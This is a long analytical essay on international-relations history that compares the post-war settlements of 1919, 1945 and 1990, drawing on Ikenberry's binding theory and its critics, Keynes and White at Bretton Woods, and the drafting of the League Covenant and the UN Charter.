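Ikenberry puts a lot of weight on the less formal ways allied governments could see how American decisions were being made and try to influence them. He calls these "voice opportunities". Roberts dislikes the jargon and says it just means giving someone a say.

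Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, concludes that the American government did not set out to build a liberal international order during the Second World War or just after it. He also thinks institutions mattered much less than many writers claim and could even be destabilising. Ikenberry partly agrees that the order was unplanned, writing in *Democracy Journal* that the American turn to building it was "not entirely deliberate".

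That concession weakens Ikenberry's theory that a victor limits itself because it sees its own decline coming. If officials were mostly dealing with one problem after another, foresight can't have been the main reason for what they did. The institutions may still have reassured the allies, but in that case Ikenberry has explained why they were useful better than why they were created.

Ikenberry makes a bolder claim about 1991, that the limits on American power reassured even the Soviet Union. In his account, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO with little resistance because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. Glaser (2019) doubts that this kind of theory can explain much about rivals. The rules and institutions governed relations among members, and the Soviet Union was outside most of these institutions.

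### Can an institution hold back the strongest state?

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), the political scientist Randall Schweller praises *After Victory* as a "hugely successful first step" but doubts that institutions can limit a leading state's power. He argues that an institution can bind weaker members if it is the tool of a strong state, but that an institution independent of the strong state has no means of binding it.

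Two well-known American decisions support him. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold when the commitment became too expensive. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without Security Council authorisation and despite French and German opposition. Glaser makes the same objection more generally, arguing that a powerful state can't effectively restrict its own ability to use force when the stakes are high enough. He thinks ordinary alliance theory, in which states band together against a shared threat, explains most of NATO's success.

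Robert Jervis, another political scientist, accepts much of this. In the 2002 letters he agrees that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He even finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry on the United States, whose power and insularity help it resist outside influence. But he argues that institutions have their effect earlier, by shaping what leaders want and what they are able to do when they decide.

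Jervis describes several ways this can happen. Officials get used to working through an institution, and domestic groups gain an interest in keeping it. GATT, for instance, increased trade and so created more supporters of trade, which prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization. Institutions can also affect which weapons a country has. Jervis thinks Germany has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. An institution might keep a crisis from arising even if it could not stop one from leading to war.

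Schweller replied that this argument is very hard to disprove, because whenever a state broke the rules, Jervis could say that it would have broken them more often without the institution. Schweller therefore proposed a test. If Jervis is right, member states should break an institution's rules less often over time, even while the leading state is losing power. If they break them more often as the leading state declines, the institution was mostly reflecting that state's power.

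The record since 1945 partly supports both men. As the American share of world manufacturing fell, the United States abandoned its gold commitment, but it also joined successive rounds of tariff cuts under GATT. Later evidence supports Schweller more. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which by the end of 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. Trachtenberg begins his article with a speech in Munich in February 2025 in which Vice President J. D. Vance accused European governments of abandoning shared values. Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture". Still, Schweller's test is how often all the members break the rules, and a few famous breaches don't establish that.

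Henry Nau, the third writer in the exchange, thinks both sides have missed what their own arguments imply. Ikenberry says that power disparity and democracy determine how far states build binding institutions, which makes those two the main causes and the institutions largely a result. Schweller says America's allies did not turn against it after the Soviet Union collapsed because they shared its goals and trusted it not to act aggressively. Nau points out that this is an odd claim for a realist, since realists expect great powers to expand when they can.

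Schweller answered that the United States had expanded, by enlarging NATO and sending troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. He also doubted that we can infer much about a country's foreign policy from the fact that it is a democracy, because the United States was a democracy both when it was isolationist and when it was not.

Other realists explain the allies' loyalty without trust or institutions. Ikenberry reports William Wohlforth's view that the American lead was too great for a rival coalition to work. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, thought such a coalition would form eventually but that nobody could say when. *Lawyers, Guns & Money* disputes Wohlforth's explanation, arguing that there were enough second-rank powers to mount a credible challenge together. It holds that the United States had no military equal partly because those states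 did not try to become one. Ikenberry's institutions could explain why they did not try, but so could Schweller's trust.

Schweller's objection is strongest against the claim that institutions can *prevent* a strong state from acting. Ikenberry's bargain only needs the limits to hold in most disputes and to put the strong state at a greater disadvantage in the rest, so that weaker states are better off inside the arrangement than outside it. Yet weaker states care most about the few disputes with the highest stakes, and Jervis concedes Schweller's objection for exactly those disputes.

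### Lascurettes: rules against a rival

Kyle Lascurettes offers a different motive in *Orders of Exclusion* (2020). He argues that leading states fundamentally change international rules only when they see a major new threat to their security or primacy, and that they write the new rules to weaken whoever poses it. They concentrate on rules about behaviour, such as a ban on conquest, if the threat is purely military, and add rules about who may belong if the rival also has a dangerous ideology. Lascurettes tests this on nine cases since the seventeenth century. *Roundtable XII-12* (Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues, 2021) discusses the results and includes a review by Ikenberry and a reply by Lascurettes.

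Lascurettes's best example is the change in American policy after 1945. Roosevelt had wanted an inclusive order run by four or five great powers, including the Soviet Union. His successors moved to a Western order designed to isolate communist states, above all the Soviet Union. Emma Ashford, one of the reviewers, thinks Lascurettes's attention to when American officials began to see the Soviet Union as a threat helps explain why only some of the institutions were global. The dates support her view, since the Soviet Union took part in the planning of 1944 and 1945 but was the target of the 1949 alliance.

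Lascurettes also uses the theory to explain why governments built relatively little in 1991, when the American lead was enormous. The United States faced no new threat, he says, so it had no strong reason to change the rules. This is simpler than Ikenberry's explanation. But Seva Gunitsky, another reviewer, warns that such a theory can be too easy to defend, because its supporters can treat new rules as proof that leaders perceived a threat and the absence of new rules as proof that they didn't. Avoiding this circular argument requires separate evidence of what leaders feared. That evidence is not hard to find for 1991, because the Soviet Union was plainly in retreat.

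The theory does much worse in 1919. Lascurettes reads the League's Covenant largely as Wilson's response to the Bolshevik Revolution and describes the League as a club designed for orderly democracies. The Covenant partly supports him, since it opened membership to "fully self-governing" states that could win two-thirds of the Assembly. However, Ikenberry points out that Wilson called for a "universal association of the nations" in May 1916, almost a year and a half before the Bolsheviks took power. Fear of Bolshevism therefore can't have produced the idea, though it may have influenced the details.

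Gunitsky adds that the United States, which had supposedly built the League to exclude others, never joined it. Lascurettes thinks this happened because Wilson was worried about Bolshevism and his Republican critics about Germany, so they wanted different settlements and could not agree. This may explain why Lodge and Wilson started with such different positions, but not the final vote, in which 28 Republicans supported membership with reservations and 23 Democrats helped to defeat it.

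Ikenberry mainly criticizes Lascurettes for leaving out what leaders learned from the past. He says Roosevelt and his advisers were trying above all to prevent another depression and another collapse of democracy. The Soviet presence at Bretton Woods is strong evidence for this. Lascurettes accepts that learning explained the cases better than the other two rival motives he tested, Ikenberry's binding and the wish to export a country's own principles. He still thinks exclusion explains more of the cases overall.

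The two theories overlap. Ikenberry says that after 1945 the United States bound the democracies together and shut out their opponents as parts of a single policy. Lascurettes agrees that a state can exclude a rival only if it persuades enough others to join its side. A victor may therefore also limit itself because it needs allies, who will want something in return. On this account, the United States was most willing to accept limits in the late 1940s because it had both a large lead and a serious rival, and the expected decline of its power may have mattered less than Ikenberry supposes.

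## What exhaustion did to the bargaining

Part of the American lead in 1945 came from other countries' temporary weakness. *Exhaustion* is the loss of money, lives, productive capacity and will to fight from a conflict. Its effect on a peace negotiation depends on who is exhausted.

Exhaustion among enemies and allies strengthens the leading state's bargaining position, while exhaustion among its own public weakens it. When the losers cannot go back to war, the victors can set terms without offering much in return. Allies who need money have to satisfy whoever can lend it, even though they are on the winning side. But when the public at home wants an end to war, leaders must bring soldiers home and can't easily threaten to send them back.

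### 1919: war debts and reparations

All three kinds of exhaustion were present in Paris. Germany's army was beaten, and the Allies kept up their naval blockade until July 1919, although they let in food from March. But the Allied armies were also shrinking, from 198 divisions at the armistice to 39 by June 1919. In January, thousands of British soldiers at Folkestone refused to board ships back to France, and the government sped up their release. The Allies could still threaten to march when Germany hesitated to sign, but they would have found it very hard to occupy the whole country for long.

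The same publics wanted compensation. Lloyd George's coalition had won the British election of December 1918 after promising to make Germany pay. Voters also wanted the army to go home, though it might take an army to collect the payments.

Their governments needed the money because they owed so much to one another. The economist John Maynard Keynes represented the British Treasury in Paris until he resigned in protest at the terms. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), he argued that these debts were a main reason for the size of the demands on Germany. The table uses his figures for loans between Allied governments, which came to nearly £4,000 million.

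| Country | Lent to allies (£ million) | Owed to allies (£ million) | Effect of cancelling everything (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,900 | 0 | −1,900 |
| Britain | 1,740 | 842 | −898 |
| France | 355 | 1,058 | +703 |
| Italy | 0 | 827 | +827 |

The British figure is misleading because about a third of Britain's loans had gone to Russia, and the Bolsheviks had repudiated that debt. If Britain's loans were worth half their face value, as its Treasury sometimes assumed, cancellation would have cost Britain almost nothing, and the United States would have borne nearly all the real cost.

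Keynes argued that an ally could afford to let Germany off only if its own creditors let it off too. If Italy could pay its allies £800 million, Italians would ask why Germany could not pay far more. France owed its allies more than four times the indemnity it had paid Germany after the war of 1870. It was also living on credit. In the first quarter of 1919 it imported about £77 million of goods a month and exported £13 million, and its finance ministry had no plan for closing the budget deficit except German payments.

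Keynes therefore wanted the Allies to cancel all their debts to one another. He also wanted Britain to give up its claim to cash from Germany, leaving £1,500 million for Belgium, Serbia and France. He thought this would be enough to repair the damage from invasion. The American government refused to cancel the debts or to accept that they were connected to reparations.

Keynes's sequel, *A Revision of the Treaty*, reprints the Reparation Commission's assessment of April 1921 and the Allied ultimatum that followed in May. The assessment totalled 132 billion gold marks, or about £6,600 million, more than four times Keynes's figure. However, 82 billion of it was in bonds that Germany would have to service only if its capacity to pay improved, which few of the experts expected. The firm demand was for 50 billion marks, or about £2,500 million. The larger number helped Allied leaders face voters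 who had been promised much more.

In *The Carthaginian Peace*, the French economist Étienne Mantoux rejected Keynes's view of what Germany could afford. He argued that Germany had all the resources it needed to pay reparations but lacked the will. He may have been right, but that is a separate question from why the Allies asked for so much. Even if Germany could have paid in full, the Allies would have demanded less if they had had no debts of their own.

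Later events support Keynes on the link between reparations and war debts. In 1922 Britain offered to collect from its debtors and Germany only as much as it needed to pay the United States. At Lausanne in 1932 the creditors agreed to cut what Germany still owed by about 90 per cent, on condition that the United States reduced their own war debts. The United States never agreed, so the Lausanne agreement never took effect, but in practice Germany had stopped paying.

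In July 1917 Wilson wrote that the Allies would be financially in American hands by the end of the war, so the United States could bring them round to its view of the peace. But by 1919 it had already lent most of the money. A lender has the most influence before it lends, and afterwards its main threat is to demand repayment. Wilson could have offered to cancel the Allies' debts in return for lower reparations, but Congress would have had to agree, and he did not try.

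### Keynes's clearing union and White's fund

In the Second World War the United States supplied its allies mainly through Lend-Lease, which did not require immediate payment. This avoided a repeat of the huge war debts left by the First World War, but Britain still ended the war nearly bankrupt. It had sold more than a quarter of its pre-war foreign investments. By 1945 it owed about £3.5 billion to countries that had accepted payment in sterling, and it held gold and dollar reserves of just over £600 million. Before the war, its sterling debts and its reserves had been roughly equal.

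Keynes, back at the British Treasury, had been working since 1941 on a plan for a country in this position. Harry Dexter White, an economist at the US Treasury, had his own plan. Both plans covered the tasks that later went to the IMF, but they differed on where the credit would come from and what a country with a large trade surplus would have to do.

Keynes (1942), in *Proposals for an International Clearing Union*, suggested treating central banks like customers of a single bank. If Britain imported more than it exported, its account would be overdrawn, and countries that exported more than they imported would be credited with the same amount. Accounts would be kept in a new unit, the bancor, which members could transfer only to each other's accounts. No country would have to pay anything in at the start, and each could borrow up to a quota based on its pre-war trade.

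Under the gold standard, a country in deficit had to cut its spending when it ran short of gold, while a country in surplus could let gold pile up. Keynes wanted both to adjust, and wrote that "the creditor should not be allowed to remain entirely passive". Under his plan, a country whose surplus stayed above half its quota for a year would have to discuss remedies with the governing board, such as expanding demand at home, raising the value of its currency, cutting tariffs or lending to poorer countries. It would also pay a charge on the surplus.

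White's fund would have lent gold and currencies that its members had paid in. *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization* (Riddle, 1943) compared White's plan with the British one as they stood after both were published.

| | Keynes's clearing union | White's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Overdrafts, with nothing paid in | Gold, currencies and securities paid in by members |
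| Total quotas | About $30 billion | At least $5 billion |
| Most the United States might have to supply | Nearly $26 billion in theory | Its quota, $2 billion in Riddle's example |
| Charge on a country in surplus | 1 per cent a year on its balance above a quarter of its quota, and another 1 per cent above half | None |
| Other duties of a country in surplus | Discuss remedies with the board | Receive a report with recommendations when its currency runs short |

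The charge would have been small. Riddle's estimates imply an American quota of about $4 billion. With a credit balance of $10 billion, the United States would have paid 1 per cent on $9 billion and another 1 per cent on $8 billion, or $170 million a year. The credit would have been a much bigger burden, because the United States would have exported goods in return for a balance it could use only by buying from other members, or by lending or investing abroad.

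Keynes's plan also left the final decision on remedies to the surplus country, so it was less coercive than its reputation suggests. The main risk for the United States was having to supply credit with no fixed limit. The plan would have given the British Empire about 35 per cent of the votes and the United States, the likely source of most of the credit, about 14 per cent.

According to Boughton's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024), the 44 countries at Bretton Woods adopted what was essentially White's plan. They raised total quotas to $8.8 billion. The United States' share was $2.75 billion, about a tenth of its theoretical exposure under Keynes's plan. If the Fund ran short of a currency, members could restrict their purchases from the country that issued it, but the Fund never used this clause.

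James Boughton, then the Fund's historian, had earlier written in the IMF's magazine that American economic and political power decided the matter, rather than the quality of White's ideas. Keynes wanted to counterbalance that power, while White wanted to add to it. In *Why White, Not Keynes?*, Boughton (2002) added that the two men also differed on policy. White cared more about monetary discipline and was more committed to including many countries. Congress would also probably never have ratified a system based on a new international currency, according to a book review from the IMF.

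Benn Steil, in *Keynes*, instead blames Keynes's arrogance and ineptitude as a negotiator. Better diplomacy might have won Britain some concessions, but in 1943, a year before the conference, Riddle already found it hard to imagine the United States agreeing to pay charges on its surplus.

Congress would have been just as wary of an open-ended commitment if Britain had been rich. Britain's exhaustion therefore better explains why it joined the IMF on American terms than why the IMF was designed as it was. A solvent Britain could have kept its trading bloc, the sterling area, and waited for a better offer.

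### What other countries contributed

The account so far covers only two negotiators and omits other countries' part in Bretton Woods. *Forgotten foundations of Bretton Woods* (Helleiner, 2014) traces part of the American plan to an Inter-American Bank, which it calls a "first draft". White had helped design the bank around 1940 to support development in Latin America, but Congress never approved it. The book also describes Latin American backing for Bretton Woods, enthusiasm for it in India and Eastern Europe, and lukewarm, inconsistent British support.

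According to a review quoted by Eric Helleiner's publisher, leaders from poorer countries, especially in Latin America, played a significant part in shaping the outcome at Bretton Woods. This corrects the older criticism that the architects paid little attention to development, as described in the University of Waterloo's *Professor Eric Helleiner publishes new book on history of Bretton Woods* (2014). UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, also connects the talks to Roosevelt's "Good Neighbor" policy towards Latin America.

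Keynes's 1942 draft proposed that the United States and Britain design the clearing union themselves and then invite others, to avoid the "confused counsels of an international conference". White wanted all the allies to take part. Britain, the weaker power, preferred the more exclusive method, probably because it would have had half the say in talks between two countries.

Helleiner's evidence makes it hard to describe Bretton Woods as simply dictated. But many of these ideas succeeded because American officials already agreed with them, not because other countries made the United States accept something it opposed. The Latin American countries were also in better financial shape than Britain. Riddle expected some of them to get through the first years without large credits, so those countries could support the plan because they liked it.

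### The American loan of 1946

Britain's weakness had its clearest effect a year after Bretton Woods. Lend-Lease stopped abruptly in August 1945, soon after Japan surrendered. In *Our Overseas Financial Prospects*, Keynes (1945) warned ministers that this would leave Britain "virtually bankrupt" and in need of about $5 billion from the United States. Without that money, he expected a humiliating withdrawal from overseas commitments and more austerity than during the war, though the worst would probably be over in five years. He did not expect the government to choose this course, and predicted that it would "accept the best terms we can get".

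Keynes went to Washington in September 1945 to ask for a grant, or at least an interest-free loan, arguing that Britain had earned it by fighting alone before the United States entered the war. He later told the House of Lords that Americans disliked comparing sacrifices but were interested in Britain's recovery (Hansard, 1945). He added that other countries were asking for four or five times as much in total, and that anything the administration offered had to get through Congress.

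The UK government's *Financial Agreement* (1946) gives the terms that he brought home:

- Britain could borrow $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest and repay it in 50 annual instalments from the end of 1951. If it drew the full amount, each instalment would be about $119 million.
- It could ask to skip the interest in a bad year, if the IMF certified that its earnings abroad had been too low to pay for its pre-war level of imports.
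- Within a year of the agreement taking effect, countries in the sterling area had to be able to exchange their current earnings of sterling for dollars.
- Britain could not use import quotas to discriminate against American goods, with a few exceptions.

Britain did win some concessions. In November 1945 the Americans wanted sterling convertibility to start by the middle of 1946. According to records published by the US State Department, they then accepted the end of the year, and later a date tied to the start of the loan. Congress did not approve the loan until July 1946, which gave Britain another half-year. The Americans also wanted to end imperial preference, the lower tariffs within the British Empire, but Britain did not promise this in the agreement, and GATT allowed existing preferences to continue.

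Some ministers wanted to refuse the loan and wait for something better. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, recounts how the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, persuaded the Cabinet to accept it, largely because he wanted to stay close to the United States. The Lords then debated a single motion approving the loan, the IMF and the World Bank. Keynes told them that without the money Britain could not take part in the new trading system for some time. Britain in effect joined Bretton Woods in return for the loan, which it finished repaying in December 2006.

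Britain had promised the United States, its creditor, that it would make sterling convertible, but it was too poor to keep the promise. It made sterling convertible in July 1947 and lost dollars so quickly that it suspended convertibility after about five weeks.

### 1990: credit for Moscow

In 1990 the Soviet Union had not lost a war and still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, but it badly needed foreign credit. In June, the West German government guaranteed a bank loan to support Gorbachev's economic reforms, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *West Germany to Guarantee $3 Billion Credit for Soviets*. In July, Chancellor Helmut Kohl met Gorbachev in the Caucasus, and they agreed that a united Germany could stay in NATO but would limit its forces and offer considerable economic aid. In *Results of the Kohl-Gorbachev Talks*, Kohl (1990) called the agreement a breakthrough.

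The largest payment came in September, two days before the Moscow treaty was signed. Kohl promised 12 billion marks, much of it to house the returning troops, and an interest-free credit of 3 billion. Together they were worth about $9.5 billion.

The payments probably did more to secure Soviet agreement on NATO membership and the withdrawal of the troops than on unification itself. One of Kohl's advisers told the German broadcaster DW that Gorbachev had basically accepted unification in February, before any of these deals. The adviser added that Germany could hardly have refused if Gorbachev had asked for 50 or 80 billion marks at that point. This suggests that the Soviet leaders bargained badly, so Soviet need alone can't explain how much Germany paid.

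### Does exhaustion matter by itself?

In 1919 exhaustion helped get the treaty signed and then made it harder to uphold. War debts pushed up the demands on Germany, and war-weary voters had little desire to enforce them. Exhaustion may lead states to sign a settlement they would otherwise refuse, but the League's history gives no reason to think it makes the settlement last.

Exhaustion does not guarantee that a country will sign a settlement. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, far more than any other ally, and in January 1945 it asked the United States for a $6 billion credit, which it never got. Stalin decided not to join the IMF. He needed American approval less than Britain did and had more to fear from opening the Soviet economy to outside inspection.

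The United States built little that was new in 1991, and its partners' finances are more useful than its own in explaining why. Its main partners had needed dollars in 1945, but by 1991 they were rich. The states that did need money in 1991, the former Soviet republics and their neighbours, could apply to institutions that already existed. The United States itself was not financially exhausted in 1919, 1945 or 1991, so its own exhaustion cannot explain the difference.

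A wider power disparity explains much of exhaustion's effect on bargaining, but not all of it. Britain expected to recover within about five years, but its shortage of dollars forced a decision that its longer-term strength would not have required. The Soviet Union was short of cash in 1990 while still a military superpower. War-weariness can even narrow the disparity, as it did when the United States brought its armies home. American forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.6 million by mid-1947, and lending became a more practical way to influence Europe than keeping soldiers there.

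The size of the disparity doesn't determine what the leading state will ask for. In 1945 the United States lent Britain money at interest. From 1948, through the Marshall Plan, it gave Western Europe about $13 billion, mostly as grants. Europe was still short of dollars but no poorer than in 1945, and Congress was now worried about the Soviet Union.

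## Urgency, deadlines and plans drafted in advance

Britain might have got better terms from the United States in 1945 if it had been able to wait. Urgency in negotiations can take several forms. Negotiators may face a deadline, a fixed date by which they must finish. They may fear that a deal on offer now could disappear later, even if nobody can say when. They may also have too few days to read the text, compare alternatives and argue.

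Urgency, deadlines and plans drafted in advance often go together, but they don't have to. A government that has prepared for years can meet a tight deadline without much strain, and one that fears losing its chance may rush even without a deadline.

A common view is that short windows for decisions favour plans that already exist. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". If this is true of peace settlements, then before the window opened, officials had already written most of what governments went on to adopt.

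### 1919: eleven days in February

American preparation began in the autumn of 1917, when President Wilson had his adviser Edward House assemble a group of experts known as the Inquiry. Most were lawyers, geographers, historians and political scientists. According to Lumen Learning's *Wilson's Fourteen Points*, they produced and collected nearly 2,000 reports and documents and at least 1,200 maps. Wilson used their work for the territorial parts of the Fourteen Points, and the American delegation to Paris absorbed the group in December 1918.

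The Inquiry was mainly preparing to redraw borders. Langbart, in *World War I Foreign Policy Records, Part II*, lists 104 of its reports on Turkey and 58 on Poland, but only 10 on international organisation. These counts cast doubt on Van der Merwe and Hadshar's claim that the Inquiry drafted a significant part of the League.

A smaller group drafted the Covenant. A British government committee under Walter Phillimore presented a first report in March 1918. House reworked it in a draft that the US State Department's *Proposals for a League of Nations* dates to 16 July, and Wilson then rewrote House's version. Jan Smuts, a South African general in the British delegation, published a plan in December, and Lord Robert Cecil, the leading British advocate of a league, wrote another. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* records that President Wilson told the other leaders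 on 21 January 1919 that his latest draft drew on all of these.

The two delegations' legal advisers, Cecil Hurst and David Hunter Miller, then combined the British and American texts. Wilson disliked the result and wrote another draft, but the conference's commission on the League worked from the lawyers' version.

Accounts differ on who wrote the Covenant. The Spectator (1928) called the Phillimore report its main basis, while another review in the same magazine, *The League of Nations*, credited Hurst and Miller with the drafting. According to *A Practical Scheme*, a newspaper report sent from Paris on 7 February 1919, the commission had dropped Wilson's scheme for one based on Cecil's. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, since each draft borrowed from earlier ones. British and American officials had been exchanging and revising texts for almost a year before the commission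 met.

The commission's deadline was 14 February, when Wilson planned to leave Paris. He had to be in Washington to deal with the last bills before Congress ended its session on 4 March. The commission first met on 3 February, with Wilson in the chair, and held ten meetings before presenting a draft Covenant on the day he left.

Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, thought that nobody could write a lasting world charter in eleven days. In *The Peace Negotiations* (1921), he recalls proposing in January 1919 that the conference adopt a short list of principles, make peace with Germany quickly and negotiate the details of the League afterwards. He feared that hunger and delay would bring communist revolutions across central Europe. Wilson rejected the proposal on 20 January. The next day, when other leaders seemed to like it, he asked Lansing for a draft, but never replied to the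 one Lansing sent.

Lansing came to suspect that Wilson was taking advantage of the general wish for a quick peace, because anyone who objected to the Covenant would delay the treaty. His account is hostile to Wilson, who had told him that he didn't want lawyers drafting the treaty. Lansing, the only lawyer among the American commissioners, never forgot the remark, and he also had no seat on the League commission. But he is fair enough to admit that the defeated peoples resisted revolution better than he had expected.

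His account makes the process sound more rushed than it was. The text of 14 February was a draft, which the conference published to invite criticism. The commission heard the views of thirteen neutral states in March and met five more times. The conference adopted the final version on 28 April. Florence Wilson goes through the changes article by article, and the table lists some of the main ones.

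| Subject | Early proposal | Final Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| Council seats | Five for the great powers, two for other members | Five and four |
| Delegates to the Assembly | One for each member | Up to three for each member, with one vote |
| Private arms manufacture | Abolish it | Council advises on how to prevent its harmful effects |
| Leaving the League | Possible only after ten years, then at one year's notice | Possible at any time, at two years' notice |
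| Military oversight | A French plan for international control of armaments and a permanent force | A commission to advise the Council |

The extra Council seats were the small states' main success. Paul Hymans, the Belgian foreign minister, told Cecil that the original plan would revive the Holy Alliance, the league of monarchs formed after Napoleon's defeat. According to 1914-1918-Online's *League of Nations*, France and Italy supported the small states on this.

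Japan did worse when it asked for a clause endorsing the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. Eleven of the seventeen members present voted for it, but Wilson ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous. At the same meeting, he defended the commission's choice of Geneva as the League's seat, which had passed by a simple majority.

More time would probably not have changed Article 10, the territorial guarantee that did so much harm to the treaty in the Senate. Lansing says Wilson's American colleagues all opposed it in that form, and that Miller and another adviser had suggested a weaker wording before the commission first met. Wilson had heard the objection and rejected it, and the guarantee was still there after ten more weeks of revision.

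Having a plan ready also gave its drafters little influence unless they had a sponsor among the negotiators. According to *The League of Nations* (Wertheim, 2012), the best-known wartime proposals would have required states to take their disputes to court and used military force to make them do so. The largest campaign groups in the United States and France supported this idea, but the League's British and American architects knew about it and chose a different design.

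### 1945: from Pasvolsky's first work to San Francisco

Leo Pasvolsky, an official in the US State Department, began planning for an international organisation in 1939, while the League still existed. The work almost stopped in the first years of the war and restarted properly in early 1942. A special subcommittee then met 45 times in nine months and sent Roosevelt a draft in March 1943. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that by 29 December 1943, sixteen months before the San Francisco conference, a revised version had the main organs of the later UN and a veto for the Big Four.

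The British work is less well known. Gladwyn Jebb's department at the Foreign Office produced an outline in 1942, but it still had no detailed scheme in January 1944, when Washington suddenly asked to start talks by the end of the month. Jebb advised against asking for a delay, according to Ehrhardt's *Delivering on Ideas*. Britain badly wanted an American commitment to peace in Europe. Officials remembered the Senate rejecting the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and feared that American enthusiasm would not last.

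The talks didn't begin until August, which gave Jebb and the historian Charles Webster time to write detailed papers on the new organisation's structure, disputes and armed forces. They also sent Washington their own agenda in February, so that the discussion would start "on lines favoured by us" and British ideas would not appear as amendments to an American list.

The American agenda was very similar to the British one. Both proposed an assembly, a council, a court and a secretariat, because both governments were drawing on the experience of the League. When the War Cabinet approved the delegation's instructions on 4 August, Churchill joked that ministers had settled the future of the world in 25 minutes. Officials had been working on the plan for two years, though ministers had spent very little time on it.

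Most of what the great powers agreed at Dumbarton Oaks came from British and American papers. Van der Merwe and Hadshar note that American accounts credit the United States with nearly all of it, and that British officials encouraged this to keep the American public on side. Britain's contributions included the Military Staff Committee, in which the great powers' military chiefs would direct national forces lent to the Security Council. Jebb had proposed it after military planners ruled out a standing international police force as too ambitious.

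Advance drafting did not settle the hardest question, which was whether a permanent member could use its veto in a dispute it was party to. The Soviet Union insisted that it could, but Alexander Cadogan, who led the British delegation, disagreed. Jebb suggested a compromise in which a permanent member involved in a dispute would have to abstain when the Council was recommending a peaceful settlement, but could still veto sanctions or the use of force.

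Roosevelt put the compromise to Stalin at Yalta in February 1945, and Stalin accepted it. Ehrhardt says that it saved the organisation and that the British deliberately let Roosevelt take the credit. "Saved" is a strong word, but the compromise closed the main gap in the Dumbarton Oaks text, and it took the three leaders to agree on it.

The delegates at San Francisco had two months, far longer than the first stage of work on the Covenant took, but they could change much less and kept most of the Dumbarton Oaks text. Australia led the opposition to the veto and proposed removing it from the peaceful settlement of disputes, but the proposal lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

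Smaller states did better where the great powers cared less. They widened the General Assembly's right of discussion to almost anything covered by the Charter and made the Economic and Social Council one of the UN's principal organs. States outside the Security Council gained the right to take part in its decisions on the use of their own troops. Latin American governments, which wanted to protect their regional defence arrangements, helped secure Article 51 on individual and collective self-defence, which NATO's founding treaty later relied on.

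American civil groups won three smaller changes to the Charter: a mention of education, provision for a human rights commission, and permission for non-governmental organisations to be consulted on economic and social questions. The State Department had picked the groups that attended, leaving out both isolationists and supporters of world government. The conference ignored the attending groups on the veto and on colonial trusteeship. Besides good drafting, the American delegation had the advantage that US intelligence was reading other countries' diplomatic cables.

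Roosevelt worked as carefully on winning votes at home as on the text. He brought Republicans into the planning early, and in the autumn of 1943, before any draft was public, the House and the Senate each passed a resolution supporting an international organisation. The Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg became a leading figure at the San Francisco conference.

The State Department sent a pamphlet containing the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. In December 1944, 43 per cent of Americans had heard of Dumbarton Oaks, and by March 1945, 60 per cent had.

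Lansing recalls that Wilson, by contrast, told a New York audience in March 1919 that he would tie the Covenant so closely to the peace treaty that the Senate could not separate them. Republican senators resented the threat and became more determined to defeat him. Roosevelt's method made a repeat of 1919 much less likely, though it may not have decided the result in 1945, because Pearl Harbor had already discredited isolationism.

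### 1990: extending what already existed

No government had a plan ready for the opening of the Berlin Wall. On 28 November 1989 Kohl announced a ten-point programme for moving the two German states through a confederation to unity, with no date set. Germany was reunified less than a year later.

The historian Mary Elise Sarotte, in *1989: The Struggle to Create Post-Cold War Europe* (2009), describes the months between the fall of the Berlin Wall and German reunification as a competition among four models. Moscow first tried to restore the four-power control of 1945. Kohl's ten-point plan would have revived the idea of a German confederation. Gorbachev wanted a "common European home", with new institutions for the whole continent. The winning model, which Sarotte calls "prefab", extended West Germany's institutions and alliances to the east.

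Its great advantage was speed. In early 1990 about 2,000 East Germans a day were moving west, and the East German state was losing control. Kohl offered to share West Germany's currency, and on 18 March a party alliance he backed won East Germany's first free election. East Germany adopted the currency on 1 July.

The West German constitution offered two routes to unity. The German people could adopt a new constitution under Article 146, or other parts of Germany could come under the existing one through Article 23. East Germany's new parliament chose Article 23, which was much faster. It set aside a new constitution for East Germany written by the Round Table, a forum of dissidents and officials.

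Diplomats saved time by keeping the talks small. The six governments agreed on the Two Plus Four format in Ottawa on 13 February. When Italy's foreign minister objected to being left out, his West German colleague, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told him, "You are not part of the game." Poland joined only for a session on its border with Germany. Kohl's government also wanted to avoid a full peace conference, where dozens of Germany's wartime enemies could have raised reparations. The foreign ministers met only four times between May and September.

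Western governments wanted to finish the 1990 negotiations on German unification before a European summit in November, but they hurried mainly because they feared that Gorbachev might lose power or change his mind. Kohl compared himself to a farmer bringing in the hay before a thunderstorm.

The fear that waiting would lose Germany the deal was reasonable. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, resigned in December 1990 with a warning that dictatorship was coming. The Soviet parliament ratified the treaty the following March, five months before the attempted coup. Still, waiting might not have lost Germany the deal, because the coup failed and the government in Moscow came out of it much weaker and in greater need of Western money. The worst risk for Germany was a change of leadership while hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were still on its soil.

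The main alternative to NATO was a security body for the whole of Europe. The obvious starting point was the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a series of meetings that had included the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada since the 1970s. Czechoslovakia proposed a European security commission, and President François Mitterrand of France suggested a European confederation. In June 1990 Shevardnadze asked for a transition of at least five years, during which the two parts of Germany would stay in their existing alliances.

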